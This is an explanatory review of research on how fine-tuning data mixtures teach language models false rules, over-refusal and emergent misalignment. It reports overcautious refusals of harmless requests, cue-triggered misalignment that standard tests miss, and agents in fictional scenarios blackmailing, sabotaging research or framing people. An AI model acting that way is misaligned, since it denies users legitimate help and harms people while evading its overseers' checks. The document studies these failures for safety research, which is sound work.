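Murray and colleagues applied TURF to Tülu 3 and found that elaborate, formal wording can make the model write code nobody asked for. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in one coding dataset. Only 15% of all the demonstrations are about coding, so "elucidate" is strong evidence that a training prompt calls for code, even though it is a poor guide to what a real user wants.

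Another false rule links LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, to SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In NuminaMath, one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 65% of the responses use SymPy and 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% of prompts in the other maths sets. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes invents the output. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary maths problems without changing their meaning, the model used SymPy 50% more often and got fewer answers right.

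A third rule makes the model skip its reasoning. Tülu 3's data includes tasks that ask for a short answer about a passage and use set phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:". The researchers put 1,500 logic questions into this layout without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average and were often a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2 7B, which had different training data, barely changed. A benchmark score can therefore depend on whether the questions resemble one of the training datasets.

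Even a few hundred examples can teach a model a false rule. Tülu 3 was trained on CoCoNot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts meant to teach models to challenge false premises. About 250 of these prompts credit an invention to the wrong person, such as by asking when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the answers say that the person didn't invent it. Tülu 3 learned to reject correct attributions too. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answered that he hadn't. Similarly, 220 examples about Tülu 3's own identity led it to sometimes state that the Allen Institute for AI had made other companies' models.

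### Testing whether the data is the cause

To test the explanation for the invention errors, Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of questions about false inventions, with answers that rejected them, and questions about true inventions, with normal answers. Using fewer questions about false inventions or more about true ones made the models less likely to reject true inventions. All the models still rejected over 90% of the false ones.

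Removing all of CoCoNot also made models reject true inventions less often, even when the number of invention examples stayed the same. The rest of CoCoNot had evidently made the models more argumentative in general, which strengthened their habit of rejecting inventions.

An even cleaner test used a harmless phrase, "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 often puts at the end of its solutions to two-part maths problems. Over 100,000 training examples contain this pattern, and 93% of the responses to prompts with the two-part format include the phrase. The trained models never used the phrase when the researchers removed it from all the training data, and used it less often when they removed it from only some examples, as the mixture formula predicts.

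These experiments stopped after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the released Tülu 3 models, preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some of the false rules and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but did not generally remove them. The false rules appeared in all three model sizes, up to 405 billion parameters.

### Failures in commercial models

Murray and colleagues also ran SURF on leading commercial models of late 2025. It searched for prompts that made the models write unnecessary code, analyse an emotional message coldly, do unnecessary maths, contradict a user who was right or refuse a harmless request. The table shows the percentage of the 75 final prompts in each search that produced a clear failure.

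| Failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Cold analysis | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Unnecessary maths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Contradiction | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Refusal | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

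SURF searches for prompts that cause failures and keeps the worst, so these figures don't measure how often a model fails in everyday use. A figure of 100 means only that SURF found enough failures to fill its list. Low figures are also hard to interpret, because the list of features came from Tülu 3's prompts and may miss triggers specific to other models.

When the researchers reworded each prompt 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version, most types of failure still occurred in tens of per cent of the answers. Some failures depended on the exact wording. Haiku 4.5 always answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" (in all 20 trials) and to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The researchers could find no simple rule that explained the difference.

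Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions used in its chat products, greatly reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. Because the companies don't publish their training data, outsiders can't check whether these failures have the same cause as Tülu 3's.

### How good datasets combine badly

Someone who reviewed the 250 invention examples would find nothing wrong with them, since every answer is true. They cause a problem only because the rest of the data has too few questions of the same form about real inventions. Likewise, a coding dataset can use "elucidate" harmlessly if other datasets do too. A filter that scores examples one at a time can't detect a false rule that the model learns only because of how the datasets are combined. NuminaMath is different, because its answers rely on a tool that Tülu 3 doesn't have, which is a flaw in any mixture.

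Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, showed that a model can learn to depend almost entirely on a cue even when every training answer is correct. They trained three models with 8 or 9 billion weights on multiple-choice questions that had "(Reward: 5)" beside the right option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. When they moved the 5 to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Replacing "Reward" with the nonsense word "Florp" in training had the same effect. Telling two of the models to ignore the marker made almost no difference.

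Without any markers, the models still got 72% to 78% of the questions right on average, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The marker gives away the answer, so it is a much stronger cue than a word like "elucidate". But developers often store quality scores with their data, and a score left in the prompt by mistake could have the same effect. If the behaviour that depends on the cue is harmful, failing to detect it becomes a safety problem.

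### Remedies

The evidence is strongest for adding counterexamples. A developer who finds that the model rejects true inventions can add questions about them with correct answers. But this works only for faults the developer knows about, and a large mixture may contain thousands of possible cues.

Another option is to weaken many cues at once by varying the surface features of the prompts, for example by writing some coding requests plainly and some requests for advice formally. Varying the names of the moves in Sokoban follows the same principle. It can be enough to make a cue less reliable without making it useless. In another of Jia and Wu's experiments, on science questions, a model followed a misleading marker 95% of the time if the marker had always been right in training, but only 5% if it had been right half the time.

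Shared writing guidelines reduce the differences between chunks, which leaves less for a cue to predict. But they are hard to follow closely. Zhou and colleagues aimed for a uniform style in *LIMA*, but by most of Li and colleagues' measures, its answers still varied more than those of chat models. Guidelines for answers also don't change the prompts, and they can't make coding and advice datasets alike, because the model should respond differently to each.

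Finally, developers can audit the whole mixture. A simple first step is to count how often each word or format occurs in each dataset and look for any that appear mostly in one dataset. They can then add or remove a suspicious feature in test prompts without changing the task, as Murray and colleagues did with LaTeX, and see whether the answers change.

OpenAI had to do something similar when its models began mentioning goblins too often. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, a reward signal in reinforcement learning had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures, and the habit spread beyond the "Nerdy" personality it was associated with. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the SFT data for GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data.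 The models also overused "raccoon" and "pigeon", but most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so filtering out every example that mentioned a creature would have removed good ones too.

### What uniform style costs

A uniform style makes a model more predictable but can also make its answers too similar. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this in the open Olmo 3 models by sampling 16 answers to each prompt and comparing their meanings. After SFT on reasoning from two teachers, the answers were 62% less varied than the base model's, and 78% less varied on a set of prompts about contested values.

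A version that had further SFT on data from more sources kept 62% of the base model's variety in its answers. This suggests that broader data restored some variety, although the two datasets also differed in other ways. The advantage disappeared after preference training and reinforcement learning, when the two-teacher line kept 38% of the base model's variety and the broader one kept 34%.

Some of the lost variety consisted of different wrong answers, which users don't need, and the proportion depends on the task. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on a test of precise instructions, but only 38% remained on one coding test. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) attribute the narrowing to the model neglecting rare patterns in the demonstrations and forgetting some of what it learned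 in pretraining. They changed the loss to give more weight to tokens the model predicts poorly and to make the model less overconfident, which produced more varied answers of similar quality.

Variety matters especially if reinforcement learning follows. In the common methods, the model attempts each problem several times and learns by comparing its successes with its failures. If it has probability p of solving a problem, the chance that G attempts include both is

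1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

A model that makes eight attempts at each problem has nothing to learn from if it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. If it instead solves every problem half the time, its average accuracy is the same, but 99% of its groups of attempts are useful.

Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, found signs that varied demonstrations prepare a model better for reinforcement learning. They trained models on correct solutions that took either varied or similar routes to the answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied routes was slightly less accurate, but it had both successes and failures on 35 of 64 maths problems, compared with 30 for the model trained on similar ones. That difference is small, but the later results favoured variety more clearly. Another experiment compared demonstrations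 from one teacher with the same number from twelve. After SFT on puzzles and reinforcement learning on maths, single-attempt accuracy on a standard maths test was 34% with one teacher and 65% with twelve.

*TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) also reports better results from several teachers than from one. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 75.0 on each of two telecoms tests with several teachers, compared with 65.2 and 72.9 with a single teacher. The datasets differed in their sources as well as their teachers, so the gain may not all come from the teachers.

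These results seem to contradict *Falcon-H1R*, where using the best single teacher worked best, but that comparison came before reinforcement learning. A developer may also be able to get varied methods without conflicting styles. When Zhang and colleagues used solutions from only one model, choosing solutions with varied methods still raised the share of maths problems solved within eight attempts by 3.4 to 6.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning. Their measure of method partly reflects wording, so some of the variety they selected may still have been stylistic.

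## Demonstrations that make a model safe or unsafe

A model trained only to be helpful will often help with harmful requests, so developers add demonstrations of how to refuse them. Bad demonstrations can make a model harmful, even well outside the subject they cover. In both cases, the model has to infer from the examples which requests call for which behaviour, and it can infer wrongly.

### Adding safety examples

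In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that a LLaMA model trained only on Alpaca data gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. To fix this, they took 2,000 questions that people wrote to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. They had GPT-3.5 turn the questions into instructions and write safe responses, mostly refusals, which they then reviewed. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 from Alpaca.

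Harmfulness scores began to fall with just 100 safety examples (LIMA had 13), and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. General abilities hardly changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.2 without safety examples and 77.1 with 2,000.

Training on safety examples also made the model refuse some harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues tested this with 50 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How can I kill weeds?" After training with 2,000 safety examples, the model was overcautious on more than half of the prompts. The researchers suspected that the training data had too few such prompts to teach the model when not to refuse.

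The form of the prompts mattered too. Models trained to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, were more likely to comply with harmful instructions, such as writing a guide to breaking into one, than models trained to refuse harmful instructions. The models seem to have learned to refuse based on how a request was phrased as well as whether it was harmful.

### Refusals and reasons

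Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced many false refusals to the wording of the safe answers. They took examples from Bianchi and colleagues' data and split each answer into a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reason for refusing, for example that counterfeiting money is illegal. They then trained base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples plus safety examples whose answers contained the statement, the reason or both. The table shows the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered.

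| Safety examples | Statement only | Reason only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48 | 71 | 39 |
| 512 | 32 | 75 | 37 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 71 | 36 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 70 | 35 |

Adding more bare refusals made false refusals much more common, while adding more reasons made almost no difference. With 2,048 examples, all three versions were about equally safe, complying with at most 2% of the harmful requests in either of two sets.

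These percentages may understate how helpful the models were. On harmless prompts, the LLM judge counted any answer with a disclaimer or ethical warning as a refusal, even if the model went on to help. Safety examples made up two thirds of Kim and Kim's largest training set, compared with 9% of Bianchi and colleagues' largest, so the exact figures may not apply to a normal training mixture.

Leaving the refusal statement out of safety examples sometimes made models slightly less safe. With 512 safety examples, Mistral 7B complied with 12% of the harmful requests in one set after training on reasons alone, compared with 2% after training on refusals without reasons. With 2,048 examples, the rates were 4% and 1%.

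Much of the problem comes from starting every safety answer the same way. In another test with 256 safety examples, Kim and Kim replaced the refusal statement with "Thank you for asking!" and kept the reason. Llama answered only 44% of the harmless prompts, compared with 39% with the refusal statement and 71% with no opening phrase. It answered 55% when the refusal was worded in 15 different ways, and 60% when the refusal came at the end of the answer. Varying the wording made no difference for Gemma 2 9B, however, so it is not a dependable fix.

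A fixed opening probably works like OpenChat's source labels, except that the model writes the label itself. It has to determine in its first few words whether a request belongs with the safety examples, and after "I'm sorry", a refusal is by far the most likely continuation. Without the fixed phrase, the model can start with the subject of the request.

Kim and Kim also showed that a model can learn to associate the refusal statement with a single word. The answers in their safety examples gave only reasons, except when the request contained "shoot". Those answers, about a fifth of the safety examples, also included the statement. The model then answered 72% of harmless requests containing "shoot", down from 88%. When they added the statement for other words, such as "steal" or "drug", the model still answered at least 88% of the harmless "shoot" requests.

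Reasons for refusing work best when they name the request. A model trained on answers such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" handled 80% of the harmless prompts, compared with 66% when the answers referred only to "this kind of behavior". It complied with 4% and 5% of the requests in the two harmful sets. Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B handled 85% of the harmless prompts and complied with 7% and 4% of the harmful requests, so Kim and Kim came close to Meta's balance of helpfulness and safety with only 1,280 examples.

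### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In the best-known case, an earlier team trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without warning the user (recounted in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

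Real training sets rarely consist entirely of bad examples, so Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary chat demonstrations. They asked the trained models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, sampled 100 answers to each, and used an LLM judge to identify misaligned ones. They then repeated the questions with a standing instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

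| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, ordinary questions | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, ordinary questions | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

A developer who asked only the ordinary questions would think GPT-4o was fine even when 90% of its training examples were bad. Without this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the Python instruction, so the instruction isn't harmful in itself. With the training, some misalignment remained under the instruction even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data.

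Insecure code differs from chat in subject, layout and vocabulary, so the model has many cues for telling them apart. To test whether one cue is enough, the researchers trained models on recipes all written in much the same way. The recipes for fish and seafood contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and all the others were safe.

When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. It gave none to the same questions without the reference to the sea, so a single difference in subject can be enough to trigger misaligned answers. However, GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions, even when only 10% of the recipes were poisoned, so the bad behaviour isn't always limited to questions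 that contain the cue.

### Why dilution hides the behaviour

The loss formula helps explain why good data hides the problem instead of removing it. Suppose that 20% of the examples are bad code and 80% are good chat, and consider only whether the model behaves well or badly. If it behaved badly 20% of the time on every prompt, its average loss would be

0.2 × (−log 0.2) + 0.8 × (−log 0.8) = 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.50

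When the training data mixes bad code with good chat, a model that behaved badly on every coding prompt and never in chat would have zero loss, so training favours that pattern. When all the data is bad code, a model that behaves badly everywhere also has zero loss, so the data doesn't favour limiting the behaviour to code. Even a small share of good chat changes that, which fits GPT-4o's low scores for bad behaviour on ordinary questions when 90% of its training data was insecure code.

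In the mixture formula, the weight on the bad demonstrator is close to 1 for coding prompts and close to 0 for chat. A question about money that asks for a Python string has features of both, so the model sometimes answers as the bad demonstrator would. Tülu 3 tends to write unwanted code in response to formal wording for much the same reason.

This doesn't explain why the behaviour is so broad once something triggers it. The models could have learned only to write insecure code, but they also gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views. One common explanation is that training strengthens a harmful persona the model had already learned in pretraining, and that this persona includes many other bad behaviours.

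Training on good examples after insecure code left much less misalignment than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 good chat examples. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and with the Python instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. The remaining cases came from two of the eight questions, so a shorter test could easily have missed them.

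Some developers instead change the prompts to try to make the bad examples reasonable responses. For example, writing insecure code is reasonable if the user asks for it to teach a class. After training on such requests, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a similar note about preparing class materials.

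Inoculation prompting works on the same principle. The developer adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 with such an instruction to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When they asked it the eight open questions with the same instruction, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if Qwen3 32B had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had. Training answers close to what the model would already write may therefore do less harm, perhaps because they change the model less.

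### How much bad data is too much

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, looked for a limit on incorrect training data. They trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, with 10% to 90% of each set correct. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, a data vendor that benefits if developers worry about bad data. Their account of the results is also inconsistent. They write in the abstract that 10% to 25% incorrect data dramatically harms performance but not moral alignment. In the results section, they call the effect of the same amounts insignificant for both, and in the conclusion they describe a dramatic drop in both at 10%.

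The researchers' descriptions of the graphs fit the results section best. Performance falls steeply once more than half of the data is wrong, and alignment gets noticeably worse only after about three quarters is wrong, except in coding, where it doesn't change. But the experiment has no model fine-tuned on entirely correct data. The point labelled 100% correct is GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the errors from the effect of fine-tuning.

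The study also tested the models at temperature 0, which could hide the influence of a minority of bad examples. It measured alignment with standard questions, which would miss any behaviour that depends on a cue. The results are therefore not good evidence that 10% or 25% is a safe amount. The Python test shows that the same model can look harmless or badly misaligned depending on the prompt, so a single limit may not exist.

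### Which bad examples matter most

Some bad examples do more harm than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to test questions were then misaligned. They used a method related to LESS to estimate how much each training example had contributed, with the model's own aligned and misaligned answers as the queries. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model, repeating the retraining 12 times for each way of choosing which to remove.

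| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| The fifth a safety classifier rated least harmful | about 47% |

Removing the examples that the WildGuard classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. How harmful an example looks is therefore a poor predictor of how much misalignment it causes, at least when all the examples are bad.

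Even the best filter had only a modest effect, because the remaining examples were enough to cause misalignment. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 295, made the model slightly more misaligned than training on the full set. The result depended heavily on which 5% was used, as misalignment reached 60% with one selection but only 20% with another. A filter would therefore have to catch nearly all the bad examples to prevent misalignment.

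The ranking also depends on the model. Paulo and colleagues tested models from three families and found that influence scores worked best for the model used to compute them. Scores from another model were still useful, but less so. A developer therefore can't rely on one list of the worst examples for every model.

The examples may differ partly in how well they teach the bad advice itself. When the researchers trained on only the least influential fifth, the share of bad advice in the model's answers on the training subject fell from about 95% to just under 80%. Similarly, in most of the experiments in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), broad misalignment grew as the loss on the bad training data fell. A dataset can therefore look less dangerous than another just because the model has learned less from it.

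They also trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to the same questions. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. The effect of the upvoted answers is surprising because readers had judged them good. Narrow fine-tuning may weaken earlier safety training even when the new examples are harmless, which the researchers discuss as a possible part of emergent misalignment. If so, checking that every answer is correct would not be enough to keep a model safe.

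### Harmless data that causes harm

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four Llama and Qwen assistants on about 1,000 appropriate answers from one context, then tested them in another where the same behaviour would be wrong. For instance, it is sensible to advise researchers to keep their data so that others can check the results, but not to advise an app developer to keep users' private data. The table gives the range of misaligned answers across the four models.

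| Training examples | Test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy of app users | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Descriptions of risky acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The researchers call this context confusion. Acceptable behaviour spreads to a context where it does harm, whereas in conditional misalignment, bad behaviour stays in the context where the model learned it. The damage is also narrower than in emergent misalignment. None of the models gave more than 2% misaligned answers to the open questions that researchers use to detect it, so a general safety test would probably miss the problem.

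Bakman and colleagues designed the data to produce this confusion. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write each training example together with a test question in which the same behaviour would be wrong, and the two often had similar wording. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the errors but left them well above their original level. They also found context confusion with Dolly, so the effect isn't limited to artificial examples. Still, the rates in the table are better evidence that context confusion can happen than of how often it happens.

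Measurements of the models' internal representations suggest a cause. The training prompts and the test questions already had similar representations before fine-tuning. Training shifted both in similar directions, which activated the learned behaviour in both.

General safety data didn't reliably help. On the privacy task, misalignment stayed high even when the researchers added up to 4,000 safe question-and-answer pairs, four times the number of original training examples. The data they tried included Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples. Adding good examples about privacy itself solved the problem. As with Tülu 3 and true inventions, examples of the contrasting case work best, but the developer has to know what separates the two cases.

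### Teaching reasons that carry over

Safety training often has to cover situations that the developer didn't foresee. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared several ways of doing this. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model took such an action 22% of the time.

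The team first trained the model on similar scenarios. They had Claude respond to thousands of them and kept about 10,000 responses in which it did not take the unethical option. Training on these responses reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. The new responses explained more of the ethical reasoning, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

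| Training examples | Amount | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with the unethical option avoided | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the advice examples, the user has a dilemma, such as how to settle a copyright dispute about AI-generated content, and Claude helps think it through. These conversations are much less like the test, because Claude isn't acting as an agent, using tools or pursuing a goal of its own. Yet they worked as well as near-test examples with 28 times as many tokens.

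Demonstrations of advice also carried over better to a separate automated audit, where the model trained on them did best in the overall category for misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios close to the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on the held-out audit measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

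The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance from the test, because the advice responses also went through a more careful process, in which Claude rewrote each one to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training, so advice about varied dilemmas did little without high-quality responses. The near-test responses weren't rewritten in the same way, so some of the gain in efficiency could come from better answers.

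As in Kim and Kim's experiments, explaining the reasons worked better than showing only the right decision, though the two studies tested very different behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues also got good results from text other than demonstrations. In one set of experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. They concluded that demonstrations of good behaviour are often not enough, and that the best approach combines them with an explanation of the principles behind that behaviour.

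A model that scores near zero on these tests may still be unsafe, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful actions in other scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) later described four more kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*.
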